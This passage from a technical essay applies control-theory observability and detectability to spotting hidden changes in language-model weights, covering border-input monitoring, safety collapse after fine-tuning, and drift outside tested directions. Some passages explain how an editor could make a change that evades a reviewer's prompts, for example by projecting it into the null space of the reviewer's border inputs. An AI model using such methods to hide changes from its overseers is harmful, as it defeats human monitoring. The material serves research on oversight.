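Written out over all the tokens, including the last, the formula is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \sum_j \frac{(Jh)_j^2}{p_j} ,$$

which is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the sampled token changes as the weights move along $h$. Statisticians call this the *Fisher information* in the direction $h$. It measures how much a small change in the weights alters the distribution of outputs.

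The matrix $J^{\top} F^{-1} J$ is also a Gramian. The linear Gramian $W_N$ adds up one matrix for each time step, and here the prompts take the place of the time steps. If the reviewer draws $n_i$ independent samples for prompt $i$, the matrices add up to

$$\sum_i n_i\, J_i^{\top} F_i^{-1} J_i .$$

The factor $F_i^{-1}$ scales each reading by its noise, which was the same for every measurement in the linear example. The sum is zero for a direction $h$ exactly when $h$ lies in the null space of every sampled prompt's Jacobian.

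For small changes, $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ also approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new output distributions, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The required number of samples is therefore about 5.4 divided by the divergence, so a published divergence can be used to estimate how many samples are needed to detect the change.

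For nonlinear systems, control engineers use a similar matrix called the *empirical observability Gramian*, which Powel and Morgansen (2020) define in *Empirical Observability Gramian for Stochastic Observability of Nonlinear Systems*. To compute it, one nudges each state variable up and down by a small amount, simulates the system each time and records the difference in the outputs. This requires only a simulator, not the system's equations. For a linear system, the method gives the ordinary Gramian, and for Gaussian measurement noise, Powel and Morgansen bound the Fisher information by the rate at which the Gramian grows. Nudging each weight in a network with 8 billion weights would take 16 billion runs per prompt, so for networks researchers compute the Jacobian by backpropagation instead.

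### How visibility varies between directions

Krener and Ide (2009), in *Measures of unobservability*, proposed two numbers to replace the rank test's yes-or-no answer. The *local unobservability index* is 1 divided by the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue, and the *estimation condition number* is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest. High values mean some part of the state is hard to estimate. In the two-state system with a leak of 0.1, two measurements give an index of 181 and a condition number of 329.

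Both measures depend on the least observable direction, which makes them unhelpful for a large model. If reviewers record fewer numbers than there are weights, the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the index is infinite, no matter which prompts they choose. The full range of eigenvalues is more informative.

In *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025), Bauer, Bialek and colleagues measured this spread for the weights of a 20-layer image classifier, which had about 270,000 weights and was trained to label every training image correctly. About ten directions, roughly one for each image class, had large eigenvalues. Below them was a long tail in which the density of eigenvalues was roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so about as many directions had eigenvalues between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The tail had no obvious lower end. Detecting a change of fixed size takes ten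 times as many samples for each tenfold drop in eigenvalue along this tail.

Bauer and colleagues estimated the eigenvalues from 1,500 images, which can reveal at most 15,000 of the 270,000 directions, but the shape of the spectrum settled quickly as they added images. The long tail of small eigenvalues developed during training. When they shuffled the labels so that the network had to memorise them, training instead moved directions out of the tail towards larger eigenvalues. The long tail therefore depends partly on the task, not just on having many weights.

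*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) measured a related spectrum in language models, over the directions from which the last layer computes its token scores rather than over the weights. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, the eigenvalues fell roughly as 1 divided by their rank, from the 2nd to the 80th, so detecting a change along the 80th direction would take about 40 times as many samples as detecting an equal change along the 2nd.

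For larger models, researchers have measured a different matrix, the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) estimated its spectrum for open language models with up to 100 billion weights. The Hessian equals the Fisher information matrix when a model fits its data perfectly, as the image classifier did, but language models don't, so one can't convert these spectra directly into sample counts. Granziol and Juarev also tested a common shortcut that splits the curvature into separate blocks and ignores the interactions between them. In mid-sized language models, its error could be as large as the quantity being approximated. Researchers often approximate the Fisher matrix in the same way, so estimates of visibility that rely on this shortcut deserve some suspicion.

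### Gramians for hidden activations

The same calculation works when the weights are fixed and the state is a layer's activations. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability–Observability Tests* (Hamadouche and Hussain, 2026) treats the layers of a feedforward network as time steps. It averages $J^{\top} J$ over a sample of inputs, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of the output scores with respect to one layer's activations, and then counts how many directions account for 99.99% of the total sensitivity.

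In a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the counts were 218, 218, 215 and 10. The last count is expected, because the final layer feeds only ten output scores. In a larger network for colour photographs, the counts were 765 of 2,048, 923 of 1,024, 501 of 1,024 and again 10 of 512. Hamadouche and Hussain checked the result by removing the components outside these directions as the activations passed through the network. Accuracy stayed at 96.60% on the digits and rose from 54.45% to 54.52% on the photographs.

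Ordinary inputs hardly move the activations along many of the directions to which the output is sensitive. When Hamadouche and Hussain weighted each direction by how much the activations varied along it, the count for the digit classifier fell from 661 to 277. A new network with 277 hidden units reached 95.45% accuracy. This weighting makes sense for compression but is risky for a reviewer, because it discounts the directions that only unusual inputs would excite. Hamadouche and Hussain warn that the counts describe the sampled data and may miss directions that become important when the inputs change.

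Picozzi tested how well such a matrix predicts the effect of small changes to a language model's activations. In 99 measurements on 11 models, the ratio of actual to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The quadratic formula is therefore accurate for small changes, at least in models with up to 1.5 billion weights, the largest tested.

An editor can use the same matrix to find a change that barely shows. Picozzi computed adjustments to the activations that would make four language models prefer true answers or flatter the user less, while changing the output on four reference prompts as little as possible. The adjustments also worked on prompts not used in the calculation. Compared with adjustments that ignored the matrix but had the same effect on the prompts used in the calculation, they caused about 3 to 6 times less divergence on the reference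 text. A reviewer who sampled only the reference prompts would need roughly 3 to 6 times as many samples to notice the change.

### Border inputs

A reviewer can also make the signal stronger, by choosing the prompt and the temperature. A language model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and divides it by the temperature $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities. At low temperatures it almost always picks the token with the highest score. Chauvin and colleagues show that

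$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^{\top} J_z^{\top}\, \Sigma(p)\, J_z\, h ,$$

where $J_z$ is the Jacobian of the logits and $\Sigma(p)$ is the covariance $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$ over all the tokens.

With only two tokens, let $g$ be the gap between their logits and $g_h$ the rate at which the gap changes as the weights move along $h$. The formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{g_h^2\; p(1-p)}{\tau^2} .$$

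If the tokens tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at $\tfrac{1}{4}$ and the sensitivity grows without limit as $\tau$ falls. If one token leads by $g$, then $p(1-p)$ is about $e^{-g/\tau}$ at low temperatures. This shrinks much faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, so the sensitivity approaches zero.

Suppose a weight change moves the gap by 0.01. The number of samples needed for 5% false alarms and 5% misses is then about:

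| Temperature | Tokens tied | One token ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430,000 | 550,000 |
| 0.1 | 4,300 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 43 | $3 \times 10^{44}$ |

The figure of 43 is rough because a shift of 0.01 is no longer small compared with the temperature. At a low temperature, a model at a tie is equally likely to give either answer, and a very small change makes one answer nearly certain. Away from a tie, the model gives the same answer before and after the change.

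Chauvin and colleagues call prompts with such ties *border inputs*. Exact ties should almost never occur if logits are real numbers, but the team found many, which they attribute to rounding and to small random variations in how servers run the model. They sent very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. Testing 20,000 prompts on each of nine open models, they found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model.

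### Monitoring models from outside

The detection method B3IT first samples a few border inputs 50 times each to establish a reference. Later it samples each of them a few more times and measures how far the answer frequencies have moved. With five border inputs and three samples of each, one check takes 15 short queries. Suppose each input has two equally likely answers. An unchanged model gives the same answer three times in a row on one input with probability 1/4, and does so on all five inputs with probability of about 1 in 1,000. If a change has left the model with only one answer to each input, all five inputs show this repetition in every check.

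Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights. They altered the models by fine-tuning them for between 1 and 4,096 steps, deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one (0.5 is guessing). B3IT reached 0.9 with hourly checks costing the equivalent of \$2.2 a year. At that price, MET, the next-best method that uses only text, reached 0.61, and even at \$67 a year it reached only 0.88. After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still reached 0.87. A baseline that uses questions from the MMLU exam detected fine-tuning poorly, which fits the earlier result that a model can lose most of its mathematical ability with little effect on its MMLU score.

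The single-step result matters for detecting hidden changes because fine-tuning that makes the shop's model refund anyone who writes in Portuguese will probably also disturb a near-tie on some unrelated English prompt. If so, a reviewer could learn that the model had changed without writing to it in Portuguese.

The team then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints (addresses at which companies sell access to a model) and found at least one on 78% of them. These endpoints cost at most \$0.50 per million tokens on average, so the results don't show how well the method works on the most expensive models. On two endpoints, the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the team couldn't see the first token.

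A separate trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. The provider's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which a 7-billion-weight Mistral model was replaced by a different one with 14 billion weights. Two others may have been similar replacements, and there is no independent record of what happened in the remaining five. The trial shows that the method is practical on live services, but not how many changes it missed, and the one confirmed case was a change of model rather than a subtle update.

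### Detecting a change and identifying it

The theorem on border inputs applies to a randomly drawn direction of weight change with probability 1. The exceptions still form a very large space. For two tied tokens, they are all the directions that leave the gap between the two logits unchanged, so each such border input rules out only one dimension. An editor can deliberately choose a change in that space by computing a projection, as the null-space methods do, though none of the changes in the B3IT benchmark were made this way. The editor would have to know which border inputs the reviewer uses. The reviewer can keep them private, although the provider receives every query.

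The theorem guarantees only that the effect of directions outside that space is not exactly zero. At an exact tie, the sensitivity grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero, but rounding and random variation limit it on a real server.

Statistical false alarms are a minor problem compared with true alarms about changes that don't matter. Chauvin and colleagues designed the method to respond to any change, however small. A new graphics card, a different compiler or rounding the weights to save memory can also alter the outputs, and the reviewer can't tell from the alarm whether the cause was one of these or retraining.

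Identifying a change also takes more information than detecting one. Suppose a model has two weights, where the first affects only its tone and the second only its willingness to give refunds. If the gap at the reviewer's one border input depends on the sum of the weights, raising either weight by 0.1 shifts the gap by the same amount, so the reviewer can't tell whether the model has become more polite or more willing to give refunds. In general, the reviewer can detect a change $h$ from a single reading whenever $Jh \neq 0$, which is true of almost all changes. Distinguishing $h$ from another change $h'$ requires $J(h - h') \neq 0$, and telling all possible changes apart takes as many independent readings as there are weights.

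B3IT is therefore useful only to people who don't otherwise know when a model changes. For a customer who buys access to a model, an alarm is a good reason to repeat the tests that matter to their business. An AI company's own reviewers already know that an update took place, and can confirm it by comparing the weights before and after. To find out which dispositions the update changed, they need prompts whose answers depend on those dispositions.

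## Detectability: whether a hidden change fades, persists or grows

Missing a hidden change is tolerable if the change fades by itself. A change that persists can surface whenever the right input arrives, and one that grows can do more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. A linear system is detectable if every unobservable part of its state dies out, which rules out hidden changes that persist or grow. Equivalently, if two starting states produce the same outputs forever under the same inputs, the difference between the states must shrink to zero over time.

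### The rank test for detectability

A mode of a linear system is a pattern $v$ that each step simply multiplies by a number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue, so that $Av = \lambda v$. A state that starts at $v$ is $\lambda^k v$ after $k$ steps, and the sensor reads $\lambda^k Cv$. The mode is invisible exactly when $Cv = 0$. A nonzero $v$ satisfies both equations only if the matrix

$$\begin{bmatrix} \lambda I - A\\ C\end{bmatrix}$$

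has rank below $n$. The Popov–Belevitch–Hautus test, which bears the names of three researchers who developed it in the 1960s, uses this matrix. The system is observable if the rank is $n$ for every eigenvalue of $A$. It is detectable if the rank is $n$ for every eigenvalue of size 1 or more, since modes with smaller eigenvalues fade anyway.

In the two-state system without the leak, $A$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 1.1, and the sensor reads only the first state. For $\lambda = 1.1$ the matrix is

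$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0\\ 0 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{bmatrix},$$

which has rank 1, so the system is not detectable. This is the mode in which a disturbance of 0.01 grew unseen to more than 1 in fifty steps. If the sensor reads the second state instead, the rank falls to 1 only for $\lambda = 0.9$. The system is still unobservable, but it is now detectable, and a hidden deviation of 0.01 shrinks to 0.00005 in the same time.

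Detectability determines whether engineers can build a working *observer*, a procedure that estimates the state from measurements. The usual kind runs a copy of the system and corrects it by a matrix $L$ times the gap between the measured and predicted outputs, so its error follows $e(k+1) = (A - LC)\,e(k)$. With the sensor on the second state, $L = (0, 0.6)^{\top}$ makes the two errors shrink by factors of 0.9 and 0.5 per step. With the sensor on the first state, one factor is 1.1 whatever $L$ is, so the estimate gets steadily worse.

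### Frozen weights and weight decay

If nobody changes a model's weights, $A$ is the identity and every eigenvalue is 1, so a hidden change neither fades nor grows. The matrix in the test is then a block of zeros on top of $C$, which has rank $n$ only if $C$ does. Detectability therefore requires full observability, which would take billions of independent readings.

Further training could in principle make a hidden change fade. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Suppose an altered and an unaltered copy of a model are trained on the same data. If the data don't bear on the difference between them, the gradients are the same for both copies and only weight decay affects the difference. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay setting of 0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 0.99999. Its half-life is $\ln 2 / 0.00001$, or about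 69,000 steps, so a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps removes about 1% of it. The system meets the condition for detectability, but the change fades too slowly for this to be useful. Halving the weight difference also need not halve its effect on behaviour. Experiments described below test how well deliberately planted dispositions survive further training.

Weight decay also moves both copies towards zero, rather than moving the altered copy towards the original. This creates another hidden change, because anything the original model did well that the new data never exercise will slowly fade along with the unwanted change.

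### How a hidden change can grow

The training data usually affect how the weights change along some directions. Near a point where the gradient is zero, a training step multiplies a small weight difference by about $1 - \eta(h + \beta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ the decay setting and $h$ the curvature of the training loss in the direction of the difference. The difference fades if the loss curves upwards and grows if the loss curves downwards more strongly than $\beta$.

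A network with two weights shows how a growing change can escape notice. Let $f(x) = abx$, and suppose training minimises $\tfrac12(ab - 1)^2$. At $a = b = 0$ both derivatives of the output with respect to the weights are zero, so to first order no test input reveals a small change in them. The loss has curvature $-1$ along the direction in which $a$ and $b$ rise together, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, a small change in that direction grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. It behaves like the undetectable mode of the two-state system, except that it eventually becomes visible in the output. Starting from $a = b = 0.01$, the output for $x = 1$ rises from 0.0001 to about 0.01 after 24 steps, 0.17 after 40 and 0.93 after 60.

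*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) derives the same effect for networks that multiply the input by two large matrices in turn. One matrix starts at zero and the other starts very small, with a size set by $\rho$. Within a time that doesn't depend on $\rho$, the directions of the product turn towards those of the target, while the output stays near zero and the loss stays at its initial value. A component of strength $\sigma$ appears in the output only after a time of about $\ln(1/\rho)/(2\sigma)$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 10^{-8}$, that is 9.2 time units, though most of the turning happens in the first few.

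Nonlinear networks show similar plateaus. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), when training starts from small weights, the loss can stay flat for many steps and then drop suddenly, sometimes several times. Nam and colleagues modelled each of a network's skills as the product of two weights. In this model, according to *Position* (2025), each skill rises along an S-shaped curve, and the skills needed most often in the training data often rise first. A disposition that concerns rare inputs would therefore tend to appear late, perhaps after the last test.

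Fine-tuning a language model differs because its weights are already large. LoRA starts one of its two matrices at zero, but the other isn't tiny, so the delay should be shorter. Hidden growth probably comes more often from training data that the tests don't cover well. If the shop's new training data include Portuguese complaints that always end in a refund, each training step strengthens that habit, but English test prompts may show little of it.

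Noise can also enlarge a hidden change. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) shows that choosing training examples at random is enough to make the weights drift among settings with the same minimal loss. In a random walk like this, the typical distance from the start grows as the square root of the number of steps.

### Will gradual drift show before it matters?

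A company that keeps training a deployed model might hope to catch any drift early. This assumes that the weights move gradually, that behaviour changes gradually with them, that the sample covers the directions in which the weights move, and that correcting whatever shows up removes the drift.

Ordinary training moves the weights gradually because the learning rate limits each step. But AlphaEdit adds a computed change to a weight matrix all at once, and a provider can replace the whole model overnight, as in the confirmed Mistral case.

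It is less clear whether behaviour follows gradually. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on 100 ordinary instructions with no harmful content, which took 25 updates. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to none of a benchmark's harmful requests. Afterwards, it gave unsafe answers to 85.7% of them, and its MMLU score had fallen from 66.5 to 52.5. They compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't prove that the change was sudden. But a company that tests only after each fine-tuning run would have had no warning.

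Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a theory in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* of why a smooth process could look sudden. They assume that a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests depends strongly on a few directions, and that fine-tuning for another task at first moves almost at right angles to them. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss then bends the path towards these sensitive directions. Displacement along them grows at least as the square of training time $t$, and the damage grows as the square of the displacement, so it grows at least as $t^4$. If the damage follows $t^4$ exactly, only one ten-thousandth of the final damage has appeared after a tenth of the training time, and a sixteenth at the halfway point. Their experiments support the claim that few directions matter, but do not test the fourth power itself.

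*Emergent misalignment* occurs when a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as reckless financial advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during such training. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, but found that abrupt turns in the weights did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. The paper also notes that a coarse pass-or-fail score can make a smooth change look abrupt. Reviewers can reduce that problem by recording probabilities and testing every few updates instead of once per run.

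### A thousand drifting directions

The last two premises, about coverage and correction, can fail even if every change is slow and smooth. Suppose a model's weights can move in 1,000 directions, and each step adds an independent random change in every direction, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reviewers' tests detect changes in 100 of these directions, and the company resets those 100 to their original values after every step.

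The visible part of one step's drift has a length of about $0.01 \times \sqrt{100} = 0.1$, and the company removes it. Nothing removes the drift in the other 900 directions. After 400 steps it has a length of about

$$0.01 \times \sqrt{900 \times 400} = 6,$$

while the tests still show 0.1, as they did after the first step. If every direction instead drifted steadily by 0.01 a step, the hidden part would reach 120 and the tests would show the same 0.1.

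The corrections also remove a useful warning. Without them, the visible part would have grown to about 2 by step 400, and anyone could have seen the model moving. Reviewers can recover this figure from a log of the corrections. The squared lengths of 400 corrections of 0.1 each add up to 4, and the square root of 4 is 2. If the reviewers have reason to think that the hidden directions drift like the visible ones, they can estimate the hidden part too. There are nine times as many hidden directions, so the hidden part would be three times as long, or about 6.

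Drift in hidden directions matters less if many of those directions are redundant. Adding the same number to every logit, for example, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) points out that the training loss does not correct such a shift, so noise makes it wander harmlessly. But even if 810 of the 900 hidden directions were redundant, the drift in the remaining 90 would still reach 1.9. The theorems on ReLU networks suggest that, at least for some weight settings, far fewer than nine in ten directions are redundant.

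A better reply is that random drift is spread over many directions. The total drift of 6 is spread over 900 directions, so a disposition that depends on any one of them moves by only $0.01 \times \sqrt{400} = 0.2$. Springer and colleagues prove that, in general, a random change in $n$ dimensions puts only about $d/n$ of its squared length into any fixed set of $d$ directions. For 1,000 sensitive directions among 8 billion weights, that is about one part in 8 million. They consider this false reassurance because fine-tuning follows a particular task's gradient and is far from random. In the example, the reassurance holds for noise but not for the steady drift, which moves every direction by 4.

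The two-layer study offers some support for the premise about coverage, though a small two-layer network is weak evidence about language models. When the only noise came from the choice of training examples, the weights drifted only in directions that those examples used. Noise added equally to all the weights made them drift in every direction that left the loss unchanged. This suggests that reviewers should draw part of their sample from the data used for the update, since the drift is likely to be there.

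Corrections may also extend to behaviour that nobody tested. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples returned their damaged models to 0% unsafe answers across the benchmark. The models still had an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance had overridden it. Copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one at the start of the reply restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. Refusals evidently share a few directions, so correcting some refusals also corrects many others.

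Relying on this for other dispositions would be risky. Rao and colleagues also saw a misaligned model recover after about 40 examples of good advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the team matched the lengths. Corrections can also do damage. In one of Guo and colleagues' configurations, restoring safety lowered the score on a reading test by 10.6 points. And spillover doesn't help with a disposition that shares no directions with the tested ones, as may be true of refunds in Portuguese.

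### Drift and bursting in adaptive controllers

Control engineers met this problem in adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters as they run, using the error between what the machine they control does and what it should do. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers found that such a controller could work well for a long time, suddenly produce large errors, and then settle down again, which they called *bursting*. Brian Anderson analysed it in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985).

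A simple machine shows the mechanism. Its output follows $y(k+1) = y(k) + u(k)$, and the controller should hold it at a target $r$ by applying $u(k) = \theta_2 r - \theta_1 y(k)$. Together these give

$$y(k+1) = (1 - \theta_1)\,y(k) + \theta_2 r .$$

The relevant state is the pair of parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which the controller adjusts from the error. The best setting is $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$. But if the target stays at 1 and the output has reached it, the output remains at 1 whenever the two parameters are equal, whatever their value, because the error depends only on their difference. Small disturbances can therefore move both parameters up together without producing an error for the controller to correct.

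The parameters' common value affects how the system responds to a bump, because each step multiplies any deviation from the target by $1 - \theta_1$. At the best setting, a deviation disappears in one step. If both parameters have drifted to 2.1, the factor is $-1.1$, so a bump of 0.01 grows into a burst, swinging back and forth and exceeding 1 within fifty steps. The large swings give the controller enough information to separate the two parameters and return to a safe setting, after which the drift can start again.

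Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) described a related instability, a slow drift that doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. The damage to the field's reputation lasted, and in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), Anderson wrote that practitioners had good reason to distrust adaptive control, partly because of bursting. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) warns that the weights of neural networks that fly aircraft may also drift to very large values without sufficiently varied inputs.

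Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that for a wide class of algorithms, arbitrarily small disturbances can cause bursts, and that the worst burst does not shrink with the disturbance. In his simulation, the controller followed a weak signal for 85 time units while a disturbance of at most 0.5 made the machine behave like a different one. The controller adapted to that behavior, moving one parameter from its proper value of $-1$ to nearly 4. Then the disturbance stopped and the reference signal rose to 1. The output surged because the new setting was unstable for the real machine.

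### Richer inputs, leakage and dead zones

Anderson's remedy was to use richer inputs. In the example, changing the target from 1 to 2 makes the next output $1 + \theta$, where $\theta$ is the common value of the parameters. This equals 2 only if $\theta = 1$, so a single change of target exposes the drift long before it reaches 2. The general condition is *persistency of excitation*. If $\varphi_k$ is the vector that multiplies the parameters at step $k$, there must be a window length $T$ and a number $\alpha > 0$ such that

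$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+T} \varphi_k\varphi_k^{\top} \succeq \alpha I \quad \text{for every } t .$$

The sum is the observability Gramian for constant parameters, taken over a moving window. The condition requires every direction to show up with strength at least $\alpha$ in every window, so covering all directions once is not enough. With a constant target, $\varphi_k$ is always $(-1, 1)$, so the sum has rank 1. The excitation must also be strong compared with the disturbances. Tsakalis's weak signal was varied enough, but the disturbance dominated it.

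For the model with 1,000 directions, persistency of excitation means changing the tests. Suppose the reviewers still check and correct only 100 directions per step, but choose a different 100 each time, covering all 1,000 every ten steps. No direction then drifts for more than ten steps without correction, and the total drift stays near 0.7 however long the training lasts, instead of reaching 6 after 400 steps. But the reviewers have to know how to write prompts for every group. Engineers face a similar limit because, as Tsakalis notes, the designer of a controller often has little influence over its inputs.

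Leakage requires no new inputs. At every step, the controller also shrinks its parameters slightly, as weight decay does. Ioannou and Kokotovic introduced this method as *sigma-modification*. A simulation in *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) shows why leakage is needed. Without it, the controller kept the output under very good control during a persistent disturbance, but its internal estimates grew without bound.

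If the company moved all 1,000 directions 1% of the way back to a trusted copy at every step, the hidden drift would level off at about 2.1, but the model would also lose 1% of whatever it had usefully learned. Leakage has a similar drawback in adaptive control. According to *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024), it makes the parameter estimates unreliable and leaves an error whose size can't be known in advance. Leakage keeps the parameters bounded but doesn't rule out bursts, and a lecture by Åström, *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, lists a paper on bursting in systems with leakage. A variant called *e-modification* makes the leakage proportional to the error, so that it stops when the controller performs well. This variant would be a poor choice against hidden changes, because they by definition cause no error on the sampled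 inputs.

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is below a threshold, so that the controller doesn't learn from noise (*Adaptive Control*, 2024). The threshold has to exceed the largest disturbance, which the designer may not know. In Tsakalis's simulation, a threshold of 0.6 greatly reduced the bursts, but the error came close to 2 while the reference signal was at 1. The counterpart for a language model would be not to retrain it in response to small differences in test scores. This would prevent some drift but would do nothing about drift that has already happened.

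Dead zones also lose their guarantee if the machine itself changes slowly. While the inputs stay in a few directions, the machine's true parameters can drift in the others, and Tsakalis calls the estimator "blind" to this drift. The error appears when the inputs change direction. He proved that the error's worst-case size depends on how far the parameters can move and how strong the inputs are, and that slower drift does not reduce it. Reviewers who use a fixed set of prompts on a model still in training are in a similar position. Slow training helps them only if they use the extra time to try other prompts.

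## Nonlinear systems: the choice of input decides what can be seen

Trying other prompts would be pointless if a language model were a linear system, because the effect of a known input cancels when an observer compares two candidate states. The cancellation fails as soon as the output contains a product of an input and a state variable, as in

$$y = x_1 + u\,x_2 .$$

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be unknown constants, like the weights of a model that nobody is training. While the observer keeps $u$ at 0, the states $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 5)$ both give a reading of 1, however long the observer watches. With $u = 1$, the first gives 1 and the second gives 6. For any two candidate states,

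$$y - y' = (x_1 - x_1') + u\,(x_2 - x_2'),$$

so the input determines how much a difference in $x_2$ counts. In the shop's model, $u$ could be 1 for a customer who writes in Portuguese and 0 for anyone else, with $x_2$ as the extra willingness to refund in Portuguese. A test set written in English keeps $u$ at 0.

An observer who only uses $u = 1$ has a different blind spot, since $(1, 5)$ and $(6, 0)$ both give 6. Recovering both constants requires readings at two different values of $u$.

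### The Hermann–Krener rank condition

In *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability* (1977), Hermann and Krener call two states *indistinguishable* if every permitted input produces the same output from both. A system is observable if no two different states are indistinguishable. Even in an observable system, some inputs may produce the same output from two different states, which cannot happen if the system is linear.

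Observability in this sense is global, and separating two states may require driving the system a long way or watching it for a long time. Hermann and Krener therefore also define a local property, *local weak observability*. Roughly, it means an observer can immediately tell each state from its neighbours. It also has a simple algebraic test.

Suppose the state follows $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$ in continuous time and the output is $y = g(x)$. Under a constant input $u$, the output changes at the rate

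$$L_f\, g = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\, f(x, u),$$

which mathematicians call the Lie derivative of $g$ along $f$. This rate has a rate of change of its own, and so on, and the experimenter can switch from one constant input to another in between. Each of these quantities is a function of the state and has a gradient. If the gradients at a state span all $n$ directions, the rank condition holds there and the system is locally weakly observable at that state. For a linear system, the gradients are the rows of $C$, $CA$, $CA^2$ and so on, which gives back the ordinary rank test.

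We can apply the condition to the example by putting the product into the dynamics, so that $\dot{x}_1 = u\,x_2$, $\dot{x}_2 = 0$ and $y = x_1$. The output has gradient $(1, 0)$, and its rate of change, $u\,x_2$, has gradient $(0, u)$. If the experimenter may use only $u = 0$, the rank is 1. Allowing $u = 1$ raises the rank to 2, even though the system and its sensor are unchanged.

A system can pass this test everywhere and still not be observable. Hermann and Krener give the example $\dot{x} = u$ with outputs $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The gradients of the outputs, $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, are never both zero, so the condition holds at every $x$. But $x$ and $x + 2\pi$ produce the same outputs under every input, and the test misses this because it compares each state only with its neighbours. Swapping two hidden units in a network is a similar jump between distant states, and it is harmless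 because the outputs stay the same for every input. A jump to distant weights that give the same outputs as the old ones only on the sampled inputs would be harmful, and a local test can't detect that either.

Hermann and Krener assume that $f$ and $g$ can be differentiated any number of times. This excludes ReLU networks at the points where a unit switches on or off, because the derivative jumps there. It also excludes outputs made of whole words, which change abruptly as the weights change, so reviewers can apply the condition to token probabilities but not to text.

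A change can be smooth and still be exactly invisible over a whole range of inputs, so ruling this out takes a stronger assumption than smoothness. For example, the function that equals $e^{-1/(x-3)}$ for $x > 3$ and 0 otherwise has derivatives of every order.

### Universal inputs

A function is *analytic* if, near every point, it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are analytic. If an analytic function is constant on an interval, it is constant everywhere, so it can't be constant below 3 and then start to rise.

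For analytic systems, a suitable input is easy to choose. Sussmann (1978), in *Single-input observability of continuous-time systems*, defined a *universal input* as one that separates every pair of states that any input can separate. He proved that every analytic system in continuous time has one, and that infinitely differentiable inputs are typically universal. In the example $y = x_1 + u\,x_2$, every input is universal except the constant ones. Sontag and Wang (1994), in *Orders of I/O equations and uniformly universal inputs*, showed that some inputs are universal for all analytic systems at once, so an experimenter can choose one without knowing the system.

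*Nonlinear Observers for Locally Uniformly Observable Systems* (2003) calls the inputs that fail *singular* and notes that even an observable nonlinear system may have them. According to *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems*, systems that are observable under every input are not typical. Singular inputs may be rare among all possible inputs, but people don't choose inputs at random. A constant input is the simplest to apply, and it also let the adaptive controllers drift.

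When a reviewer sends separate prompts to a model with fixed weights, the weights are unknown constants and each prompt is a separate experiment. Sontag (2001) proved a version of the theorem for unknown constants and separate experiments in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*. If the measured values depend analytically on $r$ unknown constants and on the experimenter's settings, then almost any $2r + 1$ randomly chosen experiments will distinguish any two sets of constants that some experiment could distinguish.

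The proof is a dimension count. Suppose each experiment has $c$ adjustable settings, and take a pair of parameter vectors that some experiment can separate. The difference between their outputs is an analytic function of the settings and is not zero everywhere, so the set of settings where it is zero has dimension at most $c - 1$. For $N$ experiments, the combinations of settings that all fail to separate this pair have dimension at most $N(c-1)$. The pairs have dimension $2r$, so the combinations that fail for at least one pair have dimension at most $N(c-1) + 2r$. When $N > 2r$, this is less than $Nc$, the dimension of all combinations, so almost every combination separates every such pair.

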